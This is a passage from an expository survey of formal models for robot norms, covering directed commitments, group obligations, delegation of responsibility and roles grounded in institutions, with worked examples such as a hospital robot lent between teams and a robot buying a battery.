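The idea that one act can count as another comes from the philosopher John Searle. Anyone can send Mark the same message, but it changes what he owes only if the sender has the power to make a binding request. If Mark hasn't made the copies by time 5, he has violated the commitment. Bob, to whom Mark owes the copies, can cancel the commitment, but Mark cannot.

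Bob can use his power only by making a *declaration*. If he sends the message as a request, it creates a precommitment, as anyone else's request would, and Mark may refuse. Software agents can tell the two apart because each message is labelled with its type. People seldom label what they say, and a supervisor who asks "Could you make some copies?" is usually giving an instruction. A robot could treat every request from a person with power as a declaration. That would work for most instructions, but it would also turn "Could you give me a hand if you're free?" into an order.

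In this model, the robot in the street acquired a duty to follow the stranger by saying "Okay". Its owner might therefore want to limit which requests it can accept, as well as who can command it.

### The parts of a directed norm

Singh's *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* gives a standard format for duties between two parties. Singh developed it for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, in which researchers and laboratories share instruments such as buoys and underwater vehicles. Each norm has a subject, an object, an organisational context, a trigger (the "antecedent") and a required result (the "consequent"). In a commitment, the subject owes the result to the object once the trigger occurs.

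For example, a researcher who borrows an instrument commits to returning it within an hour of being asked. The researcher is the subject and the lender is the object. The context is the organisation through which they share equipment, the trigger is the lender's request, and the required result is the return of the instrument within the hour.

The same format can show what it would take for "Please follow me" to bind a robot when a supervisor says it and when a stranger does. Singh does not discuss these cases. The supervisor's column assumes that a supervisor can bind the robot by asking, and the stranger's column uses Fornara and Colombetti's treatment of ordinary requests.

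| Part of the norm | A supervisor asks | A stranger asks |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The robot | The robot |
| Object | The supervisor | The stranger |
| Organisational context | The hospital's delivery team | None that they share |
| Trigger | The supervisor asks during the robot's shift | The stranger asks and the robot agrees |
| Required result | The robot follows the supervisor | The robot follows the stranger |

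The robot's agreement appears only in the stranger's column. The empty context is a problem for Singh's model, in which every norm arises within an organisation that hears complaints and can punish or expel members. If the robot agreed to follow the stranger and then wandered off, the stranger would have nobody to complain to. A designer could use a broader institution as the context, such as the law that applies in the street.

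Singh treats power as a separate type of norm from permission. A system administrator in the ocean project has the power to admit new members by creating their accounts, but is not permitted to do so without the membership department's approval. If the administrator creates an account without approval, the account still exists, though the organisation may later revoke it and punish the administrator.

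A hospital faces a similar choice if it requires supervisors to get the pharmacy's approval before sending its robot off the ward. If the rule limits only what supervisors are *permitted* to do, a supervisor who ignores it still gives the robot a duty to go, and the hospital can deal with the supervisor afterwards. If the rule limits their *power*, the robot has no duty to go until the pharmacy approves. Limiting the power seems better where the robot could do irreversible harm.

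### Who is asking, for how long and about what

In Fornara and Colombetti's system, every message includes the sender's name. A robot in a lobby hears a voice and has to work out who is speaking, or at least whether the speaker is, say, a customer or a nurse. Singh's organisations can check qualifications before giving anyone a role, so that only a qualified and currently employed teacher can join as an educator, but the robot may have only a badge or a uniform to judge by. If it obeys anyone in a nurse's uniform, a person who borrows one gets a nurse's power over it.

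A robot that mistakes a stranger for its supervisor may follow that person out of the building. The reverse mistake is less serious, because the robot can still agree to help its supervisor. Williams and colleagues propose attaching a probability interval to each relationship to allow for this uncertainty.

Relationships also begin and end, so Fornara and Colombetti use one action to assign a role and another to dismiss an agent from it. While one agent is the boss of an organisation and another is its employee, the boss has the power to create commitments for the employee. Somebody has to appoint the first boss, so the model treats the system itself as a special agent that can assign every role from the start. For a real robot, whoever installs it would assign these roles.

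The duties Bob had already created would outlast his power to create them. Nothing in Fornara and Colombetti's axioms cancels Mark's commitment when Bob leaves the company, so Mark would still owe him the photocopies. A robot could likewise still owe tasks to a supervisor who had left. Singh's model could prevent this by letting the person who is owed a duty transfer that claim to someone else, such as the next supervisor. Leaving a role ends some of its norms but not necessarily all, and the designer has to specify which.

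Authority can also pause while the relationship continues. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, describe a military commander who can give orders to a soldier on active duty but can't tell her how long to play video games when she is off duty, even though he or she is still her commander. In Singh's terms, the norm that gives the commander power becomes conditional when the soldier goes off duty and comes back into force when she returns. Similarly, a robot's supervisor could have power over it only during their shared shift.

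The last difficulty is that most authority covers only certain subjects. Bob's power over Mark covered only one task within a fixed period, but Fornara and Colombetti's general rule for bosses leaves the task open, so a boss can commit an employee to anything. The teacher–student rule has a related weakness, because it uses the course, Z, to match teacher and student but leaves it out of the conclusion. If teachers can set their students homework, teacher_of(Nao, Jake) would let Nao, who teaches Jake algebra, also set him history homework. The designer can fix this by keeping the course as a third argument, as in teacher_of(Nao, Jake, algebra).

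A designer could define a supervisor's power to bind the robot by listing either the tasks it covers or the tasks it excludes. The 2015 rules listed exclusions, which were the goals reserved for administrators. The choice matters most for requests that nobody foresaw, which would bind the robot under a list of exclusions but not under a list of covered tasks. Listing the covered tasks is safer, and the robot could still agree to an unlisted request if nothing forbade it.

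### Which relationships a machine can stand in

In all these models, a robot can take any role that a person can. Earp and colleagues ask whether the norms of human relationships still apply when one party is an AI system, such as a robot or chatbot. In their model, relationships serve four functions: care, transaction (a fair exchange of benefits), hierarchy and mating. People expect a boss and an employee, for example, to follow norms of hierarchy and transaction, but not of mating. The model covers what people expect of each relationship, not whether they are right to expect it.

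An AI system can be a good subordinate in some respects, since it works without tiring or complaining. But Earp and colleagues doubt that today's systems can judge, as a human subordinate should, which orders to refuse, and argue that designers should build ethical limits into them. This is another reason to write the limits of a supervisor's power into a robot's norms.

Whether a machine can have authority over a person is harder to settle. A robot tutor is the adept in its relationship with a child, but it may not be able to give the child a duty to do homework. Earp and colleagues set out an argument that authority requires moral responsibility, which AI systems arguably lack. On this view, the tutor is like a small child whose older siblings may play along with her orders but have no obligation to obey them. Yet if an AI teacher taught well, students and parents might come to feel that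 its instructions did create obligations. Earp and colleagues leave the philosophical question open. A designer could avoid it by treating the authority as the school's and the robot as the school's messenger.

Early survey evidence suggests that many people would resist giving a machine such authority. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 US adults to imagine the world ten years from now and rate how the parties in seven kinds of relationship should behave. Some participants read about two humans, and others about a human and a superintelligent AI. In nearly all the relationships, participants wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI, even when the human was a student and the AI was the teacher. Because the AI was imagined, they might feel differently about a robot tutor they had used for a year. Still, a designer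 who copied a human teacher's powers into a robot would probably give it more authority than these people would accept. Designers may therefore need to write norms about teachers that distinguish humans from machines.

Friendship raises a similar problem. The notation makes it symmetrical, but Earp and colleagues assume that current AI systems feel nothing and so have no welfare for a friend to look after. Participants in the survey by Reinecke and colleagues also tended to resist norms of care between people and AI. If a robot and a child are "friends", the robot would probably have most of the duties. A friend's request also seems unlikely to create a duty in the way a supervisor's does. Earp and colleagues note that people may see staying home to care for a friend as praiseworthy but not obligatory.

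The company that provides the system is usually a third party to the relationship. Earp and colleagues compare it to an insurer in the background of a doctor-patient relationship. The company can change how the system treats its user. For example, an update to the companion chatbot Replika stopped it from returning users' sexual advances. None of the five human-robot relationships fits such a company, which may neither own nor supervise the robot. If the company can add or remove the robot's norms with a software update, it has more power over the robot's duties than any supervisor, and a designer should include it in the record of who can change those duties.

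## Representing obligations within and between teams

Suppose a hospital requires its care team to restock a ward by noon. A robot in the team can conclude that somebody must restock the ward, but not that it has to do anything itself. Every member might have to bring a share, one member might be enough, or the job might need several at once. The robot also doesn't know who will take the blame if the shelves are empty at noon. These questions don't arise for Mark and his photocopies, because Mark has the obligation, makes the copies and takes the blame if he fails.

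### Who must act and who takes the blame

In *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations*, Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos (2016) distinguish three groups that a norm can involve. The addressees are the agents to whom the norm applies. The actors are those who must do something or refrain from it. The responsible parties have to make sure everyone complies, and they face any punishment.

The law that children under 16 must attend school is addressed to the children, and they must do the attending, but their parents are held responsible if they don't. If a removal company signs a contract to move the contents of a house, including a piano, but has to hire a specialist for the piano, the contract is addressed to the company and makes it responsible, but the specialist moves the piano.

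The notation has a place for each group:

- <sup>A</sup>O<sup>R</sup><sub>G</sub> φ < δ

The norm addresses group G, requires the actors A to achieve φ before the deadline δ, and makes R responsible. Writing F instead of O gives a prohibition that lasts until δ. For example, <sup>{secretary}</sup>O<sup>{chair}</sup><sub>Meeting</sub> φ addresses everyone at a meeting, requires the secretary to circulate the minutes, and makes the chair responsible. A robot acting as secretary would therefore have to circulate them, while one acting as chair would have to make sure that the secretary did.

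Either acting or taking the blame can fall to each member separately, to a representative, or to the group as a whole. That gives nine cases, which Aldewereld and colleagues illustrate mostly from schools and universities:

| | Each member is to blame | A representative is to blame | The whole group is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each member acts** | Reviewers must each return their reviews on time | Employees must do a task, but management answers for mistakes | Each child must clean their own table, or the class loses its break |
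| **A representative acts** | The group leader must hand in a report, or every student in the group fails | The secretary must take minutes, and the chair answers for them | The child who broke a flowerpot must confess, or the class loses its break |
| **All act together** | Children may not enter a shop in groups of more than three | PhD students must pack their supervisor's things, or the supervisor gets the blame | The children must clean the classroom together, or the class loses its break |

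A robot needs the row to know what to do. If each member acts separately, the robot can do its part at any time before the deadline. If all act together, as when several people lift a table, it must time its movements to theirs. The column matters when somebody else fails. A robot whose whole team takes the blame has a reason to check on its teammates, whereas a reviewer has no such reason to check on other reviewers.

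Every obligation in this notation is to achieve a result by a deadline. The notation doesn't cover obligations to maintain a condition, which Aldewereld and colleagues leave to later work. The care-home robot's duty to stay in the common area until six is one such obligation. A designer could instead express it as a prohibition on leaving the common area before six.

### Finding one's place in a group norm

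Aldewereld and colleagues require every actor to be under the power of at least one responsible party and at least one addressee, because it makes little sense to hold people responsible for actors they cannot influence. They define power as a relation between roles. If the ward manager role has power over the care robot role, any ward manager can call on any care robot, and the robot should comply without question. This kind of power is cruder than Bob's normative power over Mark, which covered one task within a fixed period.

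The definition also gives robots with the same role power over each other, because every role has power over itself, and one agent has power over another if any of its roles has power over any of the other's. Two care robots could therefore keep handing the same job back to each other. Aldewereld and colleagues warn designers about such loops and mention a stricter definition, under which only one of two agents could have power over the other.

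Given a norm and the organisation's records, an agent works out its position as follows:

1. If the norm addresses it, it looks for a responsible party over whom it has power. If that fails, it looks for actors itself.
2. If it is responsible, it agrees with the other responsible parties on who will take charge. Whoever takes charge looks for actors under their power.
3. If it is an actor, it finds the smallest teams whose combined abilities would achieve the result, and tries to coordinate with one that includes it.
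4. If it is none of these, it can ignore the norm.

Aldewereld and colleagues wrote this procedure in pseudo-code and traced it on paper for six software agents that provide computing for a scientific experiment. A domain expert and a computing officer share responsibility for the experiment, but the expert takes charge because the officer has no power over the agents that supply data and processing. The agents that supply storage, data and processing then pool their abilities. The trace assumes the agents agree, because the paper does not specify how they negotiate. In the worst case, the search also grows exponentially with the sizes of the three groups, which could be a problem in a large hospital.

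The notation leaves out the party to whom the team owes its duty. Aldewereld and colleagues describe norms from that party's point of view, so they saw no need to name it. That is reasonable if one organisation makes all the demands, but a robot that receives requests from several teams has to know which of them it would wrong by not acting.

### Turning a team's duty into individual tasks

Van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues show in *Implementing Collective Obligations in Human-Agent Teams using KAoS Policies* that general rules for teamwork can decide which member has to act. The KAoS framework keeps rules, called policies, outside the robots' own programs. Before a robot acts, a separate program called a guard checks which policies apply. A policy can permit, forbid or require an action, or waive a requirement. For example, one policy can make every robot beep before it moves, whoever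 built it.

A *collective obligation* is a duty that belongs to a team as a whole, such as keeping a crew safe. How to ensure safety depends on what has gone wrong, so somebody first has to make a plan. KAoS then records that the plan *counts as* ensuring safety in that situation. The team has fulfilled its obligation once its members have carried out the plan, no matter who does each part.

If the team has a leader, four policies apply:

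- The leader takes on the team's collective obligations as its own.
- Members who notice an event that triggers such an obligation must tell the leader.
- The leader may ask members to perform actions.
- The leader may make plans.

If there is no leader, a member who notices the event and can deal with it must become the leader. A member who can't deal with it must alert the whole team. The KAoS directory registers a new leader only if there isn't one already, so two members cannot take over at once.

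Van Diggelen and colleagues tested these policies in a simulated Mars mission, with software agents playing five astronauts and two rovers. An astronaut called Benny has a spacesuit failure and risks hypothermia, and his companion Brenda notices. In the most centralised version of the team, Brenda tells the appointed leader, Herman, who now has a duty to ensure safety. Herman makes a plan and asks a rover to bring Benny to the base, then Albert to operate on him, then Anne to nurse him. He waits for each to finish before asking the next.

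In the version with the most freedom for members, nobody is leader at the start. Brenda alerts everyone, and Anne becomes leader. She puts all three tasks to the team at once, and the same rover, Albert and Herman each take one. The collective obligation is the same as in the other version, but here Anne has the duty to plan instead of Herman. KAoS supports eight such team designs, depending on whether the leader is appointed in advance, whether requests go to individuals or to the team, and who makes sure the steps happen in order. A central leader can choose the best agent for each job and is easy to hold accountable, but the team may be unable to act if the leader becomes unavailable.

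The policies allow a leader to ask a member to do something, but none requires the member to do it. In the log of the centralised team, Herman asks the rover to fetch Benny and it does so, but the log shows no obligation to fetch him. The rover's program just carries out the request. When a request goes to the whole team, however, KAoS adds the task to the team's collective obligations. A member who can do the task must then take the lead on it, and so acquires a duty to carry it out. A designer who wanted robots to explain why they obey would need a similar rule for individual requests.

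The simulation shows that the same set of policies can produce different divisions of work without changes to the agents' programs. It provides less evidence about real emergencies because the actions were screen animations, every step succeeded, and van Diggelen and colleagues left replanning after a failure to future work.

### Teams and subteams on a Navy pier

*Policy Management across Multiple Platforms and Application Domains* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2008) describes an earlier field exercise in which KAoS governed physical robots. Two people and five robots had to find and catch an intruder hiding on a cluttered Navy pier. One person, the Commander, directed the search from out of sight of the pier, while the other, the Lieutenant, worked alongside the robots.

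The Commander split the team into two subteams by speaking to the system. One subteam had two robots, one of which was the leader. The other had two robots under the Lieutenant. The fifth robot, the tBot, could move through tight spaces and belonged to neither subteam.

The chain-of-command policies permitted a robot to act on requests only from its team leader or someone higher up. If someone higher up gave it a job directly, the robot had to tell its team leader. This rule prevents a senior manager from sending a robot away without its supervisor knowing where it has gone, which a simple power relation would allow.

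The searchers found the intruder behind obstacles that only the tBot could get through. The Lieutenant tried to command the tBot, but the system told him that he was not authorised. He asked the Commander, who told the tBot to join the Lieutenant's team. The Lieutenant could then steer it through the obstacles to the intruder.

The Commander's instruction changed the tBot's team but not the speaker, the robot or the job. With the 2015 rules of Briggs and Scheutz, someone would have had to enter a new fact that the Lieutenant was the tBot's superior. KAoS could derive his authority from who led the team and who belonged to it, which were facts it already used for other purposes.

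These policies also permit robots to obey their leaders but do not require it. The duties they create mostly concern communication, such as acknowledging a request or reporting when a task is finished. The Commander could add such duties during the mission. He told the system that he wanted to know when each team was in position, and the robots then had to report it. The policies blocked other requests if they came from the wrong people, and the robots carried out the rest.

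The exercise demonstrated only one mission. It shows that robots can follow changes of team and leader while they work, but it does not show how often the policies would wrongly block or accept a request in other missions.

### What delegation passes on

Delegation can pass on a task, responsibility for the result, or authority to make requests, and these can go to different parties. When the Commander moved the tBot, he gave the Lieutenant authority over it before it had a task, and kept his authority over both. Herman gave the rover the task of fetching Benny, but no authority over Albert or Anne.

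Responsibility is harder to hand over. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, use T<sub>x</sub>α to mean that x is responsible for action α being done, whether by x or by someone else. S<sub>x</sub> means that x is responsible for some state of affairs. If manager x has made robot y responsible for a delivery α, the result is S<sub>x</sub>T<sub>y</sub>α, and two conclusions follow:

- S<sub>x</sub>T<sub>y</sub>α ⇒ T<sub>y</sub>α: the robot is responsible for the delivery.
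- S<sub>x</sub>T<sub>y</sub>α ⇒ T<sub>x</sub>α: so is the manager.

The second rule comes from an old legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts themselves. When a manager acts through a robot, the robot becomes responsible and the manager remains responsible too.

People are not responsible for everything that happens after they hand something over. Norman and Reed imagine a consultant who releases a patient from a psychiatric ward, who then goes home and murders his family. Under one version of their rules, the consultant is responsible for having made the murders possible, which resembles negligence. Under a stronger version, which Norman and Reed think is unreasonable for many social systems, the consultant could be responsible for the murders themselves. By the same reasoning, a manager who lends a robot to another team might be negligent if that team was known to be careless,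 but would not be directly responsible for what the team did with it.

Aldewereld and colleagues allow agents to transfer responsibility. If two agents are both responsible for two results, they may agree that each will answer for only one. This is convenient for the agents, but the party waiting for the results may have one fewer agent to hold responsible for each. A designer could require that party's consent before such a split takes effect.

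A request to a group can leave it unclear how far each member is responsible for the others. Suppose Alice and John must both submit their timesheets, and only Alice does. If each is responsible only for their own, Alice has done everything required of her. Norman and Reed prefer a stronger reading for teams, in which Alice must also see to it that John submits his. If a team is told "Someone shut the door!", every member is responsible for seeing to it that at least one of them does. Without that shared responsibility, the door could stay open and no particular person would have failed.

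They generalise this to a minimum number of people. Suppose at least two of x, y and z must attend a meeting. Each of the three is then responsible for ensuring that at least one pair attends: x and y, x and z, or y and z. If x and z agree to go, y can stay away. But if z falls ill, x and y are the only pair left, so y has to go. A robot in y's place would have a new task without anyone making a new request, so it must keep track of a group request even after others have volunteered.

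The logic does not determine who may delegate to whom, because Norman and Reed treat organisational structure separately. A role-based model can provide that information. In *How Could We Model Cohesiveness in Team Social Fabric in Human-Robot Teams*, Kruijff (2012) proposes that each role should list the roles its holder takes directions from, the goals the holder can negotiate, the actions the holder can decide on, and whom to tell if the robot fails. When a team borrows a robot, the last item matters as much as the first, because the robot might otherwise report the failure only to the team that lent it.

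### A request from another team

The following case is an invented illustration that combines parts of these models. A hospital's care team has a robot, r. Lee, who manages the team, has agreed to lend r to the maintenance team for carrying jobs from 2 pm to 4 pm. At 2.30 pm Dana, a maintenance worker, asks r to take her tools to the boiler room. The robot has seven facts:

1. r belongs to the care team.
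2. Lee manages the care team.
3. Lee agreed to lend r to the maintenance team for carrying jobs from 2 pm to 4 pm.
4. It is 2.30 pm.
5. Dana belongs to the maintenance team.
6. Dana has asked r to take her tools to the boiler room.
7. Taking tools to the boiler room is a carrying job.

It also has three norms:

- **Loan:** a team's manager can lend one of the team's robots to another team, for a given kind of job and during given hours.
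- **Service:** if a robot is on loan to a team and a member asks it for a job of the agreed kind, it owes that team the job.
- **Post:** a care-team robot must stay on the ward unless it is on loan.

In symbols, where U is the borrowing team, K the kind of job, b the speaker and φ the requested result, the service norm is:

- onLoan(r, U, K) ∧ memberOf(b, U) ∧ asks(b, r, φ) ∧ kind(φ, K) ⇒ O(r→U)φ

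Facts 1 to 4 and the loan norm imply onLoan(r, maintenance, carrying). Facts 5 to 7 satisfy the other conditions of the service norm, so r has an obligation to the maintenance team to deliver the tools. The loan also suspends r's duty to stay on the ward, so r may leave.

The next table removes one fact at a time and leaves the other six in place. It assumes that no other norms apply.

| What changes | Verdict on taking the tools | Reason |
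|---|---|---|
| 1. r belongs to the pharmacy | No duty under this loan; the pharmacy's rules decide whether r may go | Lee cannot lend another team's robot |
| 2. Lee is a nurse, not the manager | Forbidden | The loan is invalid, so r must stay on the ward |
| 3. There is no agreement | Forbidden | r is not on loan |
| 4. It is 4.30 pm | Forbidden | The loan has ended |
| 5. Dana works for an outside contractor | Permitted but not obligatory | r is on loan, but not to her team |
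| 6. Dana only remarks that her tools are heavy | Permitted but not obligatory | She has not asked for anything |
| 7. The hospital counts moving tools as repair work, not as a carrying job | Permitted but not obligatory | r is on loan, but only for carrying jobs |

Removing fact 2, 3 or 4 turns an obligation into a prohibition, because the loan both creates r's duty to the maintenance team and releases r from the ward. Removing fact 5, 6 or 7 leaves the loan in force, so r is still allowed to help as a favour. A robot that recorded only "obliged" or "not obliged" would treat the contractor at 2.30 and Dana at 4.30 the same way, although it is allowed to help only the contractor.

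The robot owes this duty to the maintenance team, not to Dana. If she goes home ill, a colleague can still expect the tools to arrive. Lee has given the maintenance workers two hours' authority to make certain requests, but the care team remains answerable for the loan. In the notation of Aldewereld and colleagues, where φ is the delivery of the tools, this is <sup>{r}</sup>O<sup>{Lee}</sup><sub>Care</sub> φ < 4 pm. The norm applies to the care team, r must act, and Lee is responsible for any failure. Dana cannot lend r to the contractor because she doesn't manage the team it belongs to.

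The norms still have two problems. If Dana asks at 3.50 for a job that takes twenty minutes, r acquires a duty that it can't complete before the loan ends. At 4 pm it must be back on the ward, and the care team has also missed its deadline. To avoid this, the service norm could cover only jobs that r can finish in time. The norms also don't let Lee recall r early, so a request from Lee at 3 pm would compete with Dana's. The two managers could add a recall clause to the agreement, perhaps for emergencies only.

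### From design tools to working robots

A recent design tool could help the hospital plan such a loan before it bought or programmed a robot. *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination* (IJtsma and Hargis, 2026) represents a team's work as a network that links each function to the information and physical resources it uses or produces. For every function, the model can record whether an agent can perform it, has permission to perform it, and is accountable for the outcome. For the loan, the model would record that robot r can carry tools at any hour, that it has permission to carry them for maintenance only between two and four, and that Lee remains accountable for the outcome.

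The tool also treats coordination as work that takes time. Before the loan starts, someone must check whether r has enough charge and whether the ward can spare r. A designer can simulate how the demand for this work rises and falls over a shift. IJtsma and Hargis demonstrate the tool with a case study in disaster robotics. They built it for people who design teams, and a robot cannot use it during a shift to work out whether Dana's request is binding.

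Very little of the reasoning in the loan example has been implemented on robots. Kruijff wrote in 2012 that no fully functional model of human-robot teaming existed yet, and he was still working on a formal version of his own. The group-norm procedure exists as pseudo-code, the logic of delegation as axioms, and the KAoS treatment of collective obligations as a simulation. Of these models, only the KAoS chain-of-command policies governed physical robots. In that case, a single Commander on the pier had authority over both subteams and could decide who controlled the tBot. Lee and the maintenance manager may have no common superior available, so r would have to derive its duty from the agreement between them, which none of these projects reports a robot doing.

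## Representing roles and the duties attached to them

In the loan example, the robot had to stay on the ward because it was a care-team robot, and any robot that replaced it would have had the same duty. A role is a position whose duties apply to whoever fills it. Those duties exist before anyone fills the role, just as a hospital can list the duties of a night nurse while the post is vacant.

Designers can therefore check a role for mistakes before a robot takes it up. Gunay and Yolum write each role as a set of commitments and look for conflicts between commitments, either within one role or across two roles in the same organisation. A robot whose role contained such a conflict could not meet all its duties.

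### What taking up a role does

Fasli (2004), in *Formal Systems ∧ Agent-Based Social Simulation = ⊥?*, describes a logic that turns the duties of a role into the duties of a particular agent. Every role in this logic belongs to a relationship, so a student has a supervisor and a player has a team. If agent x takes up role a in the relationship *rel*, and the role involves bringing about φ, then x owes φ to someone who has another role in that relationship:

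- RoleSCom(a, φ) ∧ In(x, a, rel) ⇒ ∃y, b: In(y, b, rel) ∧ SCom(x, y, φ) ∧ x ≠ y

RoleSCom(a, φ) describes the role itself and can be true while nobody fills it. In(x, a, rel) records that x has taken it up. SCom(x, y, φ) means that x has a *social commitment* to y, which has four parts:

1. x has a directed obligation to y to bring about φ.
2. y has a right over x, such as the right to impose a penalty if x fails.
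3. x intends to bring about φ.
4. x and y both believe all this, and each believes that the other does.

Fasli had already linked roles to commitments, and commitments to directed obligations, in *On Commitments, Roles, and Obligations* (2002). The third part implies that everyone in a role intends to do its duties. This isn't always true of people, since a nurse who has decided to skip a round is still a nurse and still has the duty. It fits robots better, because a designer can make sure that a robot adopts the goals of its role.

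In Fasli's example, John is a PhD student and Sandy is his supervisor. The role of student involves following advice, so John owes it to Sandy to follow Sandy's advice. On Friday Sandy asks him to finish a paper by Monday, and Fasli adds a new commitment, SCom(John, Sandy, writePaper).

No rule in the logic produces that commitment. Presumably finishing the paper counts as following advice, but Sandy's request appears only in the story, and the logic couldn't distinguish it from a request to wash the car. Fasli acknowledges that the logic can describe a situation but not how it changes, which is why the example needs phrases like "On Friday morning". A robot needs the missing step, because if its role includes assisting the ward staff, it has to work out which requests count as asking for that assistance.

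John also plays football on Sundays, and he misses a match to write the paper. He tells the team, which doesn't punish him, and he remains a player. Taken literally, the rule above does not allow this, because it commits John to playing for as long as he is a player. To let him miss one match, a designer would have to narrow the duty, for example to playing unless he has told the team he can't.

In Fasli's logic, an agent may leave a role when it has fulfilled its commitments or can no longer fulfil them, and it must tell the other party. It may also leave because the role no longer benefits it. That is reasonable for a footballer, but a hospital would probably want its robot to stay in a role until a manager released it.

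When an agent takes up a role, the duties of other agents can change too. Silva, Pereira and Lima (2015), in *Institutional Robotics*, simulated small wheeled robots that carried virtual items between two rooms through a corridor too narrow for two robots to pass each other. When two robots met there head-on, they moved to opposite ends, became traffic regulators and told the other robots when to stop and go. The regulators synchronised their signals so that robots entered from only one end at a time.

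The robot could carry out its role only because the other robots stopped when told. Silva and colleagues therefore distinguish between how a robot gets a role, how others recognise that it has the role, and whether they let it act in that role. Fasli's rule covers only what follows once an agent has the role.

### Separating a role from whoever fills it

Models of multi-agent organisations have long kept roles separate from agents. MOISE+, by Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, describes roles, groups and the links between them without naming any agents, and records separately which agents belong to the organisation. One role can inherit from another, so a head nurse could have all the duties of a nurse and some extra ones. Further layers specify the organisation's goals and which roles must or may pursue them.

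OperA makes the same separation with three models. The organisational model describes the roles, the social model records which agents have taken them on, and the interaction model describes what those agents do together. An agent takes on a role through a "social contract", and rules about its capabilities and plans can limit which roles it may take.

In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) found both approaches too remote from physical robots. They write that agents in the MOISE+ family cannot violate norms, which would make it hard to describe a shop where a customer might leave without paying. More generally, they found that such models leave out most details of the agents, often cannot check whether behaviour complies with the norms, and mostly lack a way to plan and carry out behaviour that does.

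Robot planners had nearly the opposite problem. Several could take account of norms or of what people were doing, but almost all tied the norms to one setting, so a designer who had written a shop's rules for one robot would have to rewrite them for a different robot or a different shop.

### The institution and the place where it applies

Tomic and colleagues solve this by writing the rules of a social situation once, as an *institution*, and connecting them to each setting separately. An institution has four parts:

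- I = ⟨Arts, Roles, Acts, Norms⟩

Arts are artifacts, the kinds of object that matter in the situation. In football these include the ball, the field and the goals. Roles include goalkeeper and referee, and Acts include defending and scoring. Most norms apply a word such as "must" or "before" to one or more triples, each made up of a role, an action and either an artifact or another role. There are three kinds of norm:

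| Kind of norm | What it regulates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Which actions a role requires | must((goalkeeper, defend, ownGoal)) |
| Modal | Where, when or how actions take place | inside((player, plays, footballField)) |
| Cardinality | How many agents may have a role | One goalkeeper per team |

A norm can also forbid an action, as in mustNot((referee, play, footballField)).

The setting, called the *domain*, contains particular things rather than kinds of things. It lists the agents, the objects and the behaviours that the agents can perform, such as walking or kicking. It also lists *affordances*, which record which agent can perform which behaviour with which object or other agent. It has variables for whatever can change, such as the position of the ball or whether a robot is kicking.

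Three groundings connect the institution to the domain:

- The role grounding assigns agents to roles.
- The action grounding says which behaviours count as which actions.
- The artifact grounding says which objects count as which artifacts.

When children play football in a meadow, for example, the meadow counts as the field and two trees as the goalposts. Tom is the goalkeeper, and shooting the ball counts as attacking. With a different set of groundings, the same institution could regulate a match between robots. Changing the role grounding adds an agent to the game or removes one, without any change to the norms.

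A grounding is *admissible* if the agents can do what their roles require and each role has the right number of agents. If blocking is the only behaviour that counts as defending, a robot that can't block a ball cannot be the goalkeeper. This check on ability comes before the robot takes the role, whereas Briggs and Scheutz's program looked for a way to achieve a goal only after a person had asked for it.

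### When behaviour satisfies a norm

A *trajectory* records the value of every variable at each moment over some period. It might show that a robot was moving at times 2 and 3, that it kicked at time 4, and that the ball had moved by time 5. Tomic and colleagues define the meaning of a norm as the set of trajectories that satisfy it. For "must", the set is:

- {(I, τ) | ∀a ∈ A<sub>role</sub> ∃b ∈ B<sub>act</sub> ∃t ∈ I: active(b, a)(τ(t)) = true}

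Here I is the period (not the institution), τ gives the state of the domain at each time t, A<sub>role</sub> is the set of agents with the role, and B<sub>act</sub> is the set of behaviours that count as the action. In words, every agent with the role must perform the action at least once during the period. The other norms in the examples have similar definitions:

- **at:** whenever an agent with the role performs the action, it is where the artifact is.
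- **use:** whenever it performs the action, it uses an object that counts as the artifact.
- **before:** if the first action and the second both happen, the first happens earlier.

A trajectory *adheres* to the institution if the grounding is admissible and the trajectory satisfies every norm. To check this, a program turns the norms and the recorded values into constraints and tests whether they can all hold at once. A planner can also use the norms as constraints while it searches, so that the plan it finds complies with them.

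### Buying a battery

The main worked example is a sale with two roles, buyer and seller, and one agent in each. The buyer must pay and receive the goods, and the seller must receive the payment and give the goods. Under four "use" norms, payment involves a form of payment and the handover involves the goods. One "before" norm requires the buyer to pay before receiving the goods.

A Nao robot is the buyer, and a person named Sally is the seller. Cash counts as the form of payment and a battery as the goods. Giving counts as paying when the buyer does it and as handing over the goods when the seller does it. This grounding is admissible because both agents can give and take cash and batteries.

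Tomic and colleagues compare two stories:

| Time | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Nao offers cash | Nao offers cash |
| 3 | Sally takes the cash | Sally takes the cash |
| 4 | Sally gives Nao the battery | Sally gives Nao the cash back |

The first story adheres to the institution. Both agents perform every required action with the right object, and Nao pays at times 2 and 3, before it receives the battery at time 4.

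The second story also satisfies all four "must" norms. The definition of "must" does not depend on the object, so when Sally gives back the cash, her behaviour counts as giving the goods. The story fails the "use" norms because cash is not a battery. Without those norms, a seller could meet every obligation by returning the customer's money.

Suppose instead that Nao took the battery and left without paying. Nao would not violate the "before" norm, which applies only if both actions happen, but would violate the obligation to pay. To rule out even simple kinds of cheating, the designer has to combine several norms and check exactly what each one means.

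### The runner and the catcher

Tomic and colleagues also tried the framework on real robots, using a children's game. Letters lie at several places on the floor. A runner goes from letter to letter and may leave each one only after saying a word that begins with it. A catcher follows and wins by reaching the runner before the runner moves on.

The two robots had different abilities. The Turtlebot could drive to any letter and say words. The mbot could also say words, but it could move only by following signals from tags in the floor towards a tag reader on another robot or a child's shoe. The Turtlebot was therefore the runner and the mbot the catcher. Swapping the roles would have made the grounding inadmissible, because the mbot could not drive to a letter by itself.

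A planner generated behaviour that complied with the norms, and the robots carried it out. Tomic and colleagues then made a child the runner by changing only the role grounding. The institution stayed the same, and the mbot chased the child.

The demonstration shows that a program can move a role from a robot to a person without new norms. It doesn't show how reliably the robots follow the norms, since Tomic and colleagues don't report the number of games or violations. The norms are also looser than the game's rules, which require the runner to visit every letter. In the norms, "must" requires each action only once, so a runner who visited one letter and said one suitable word would satisfy them.

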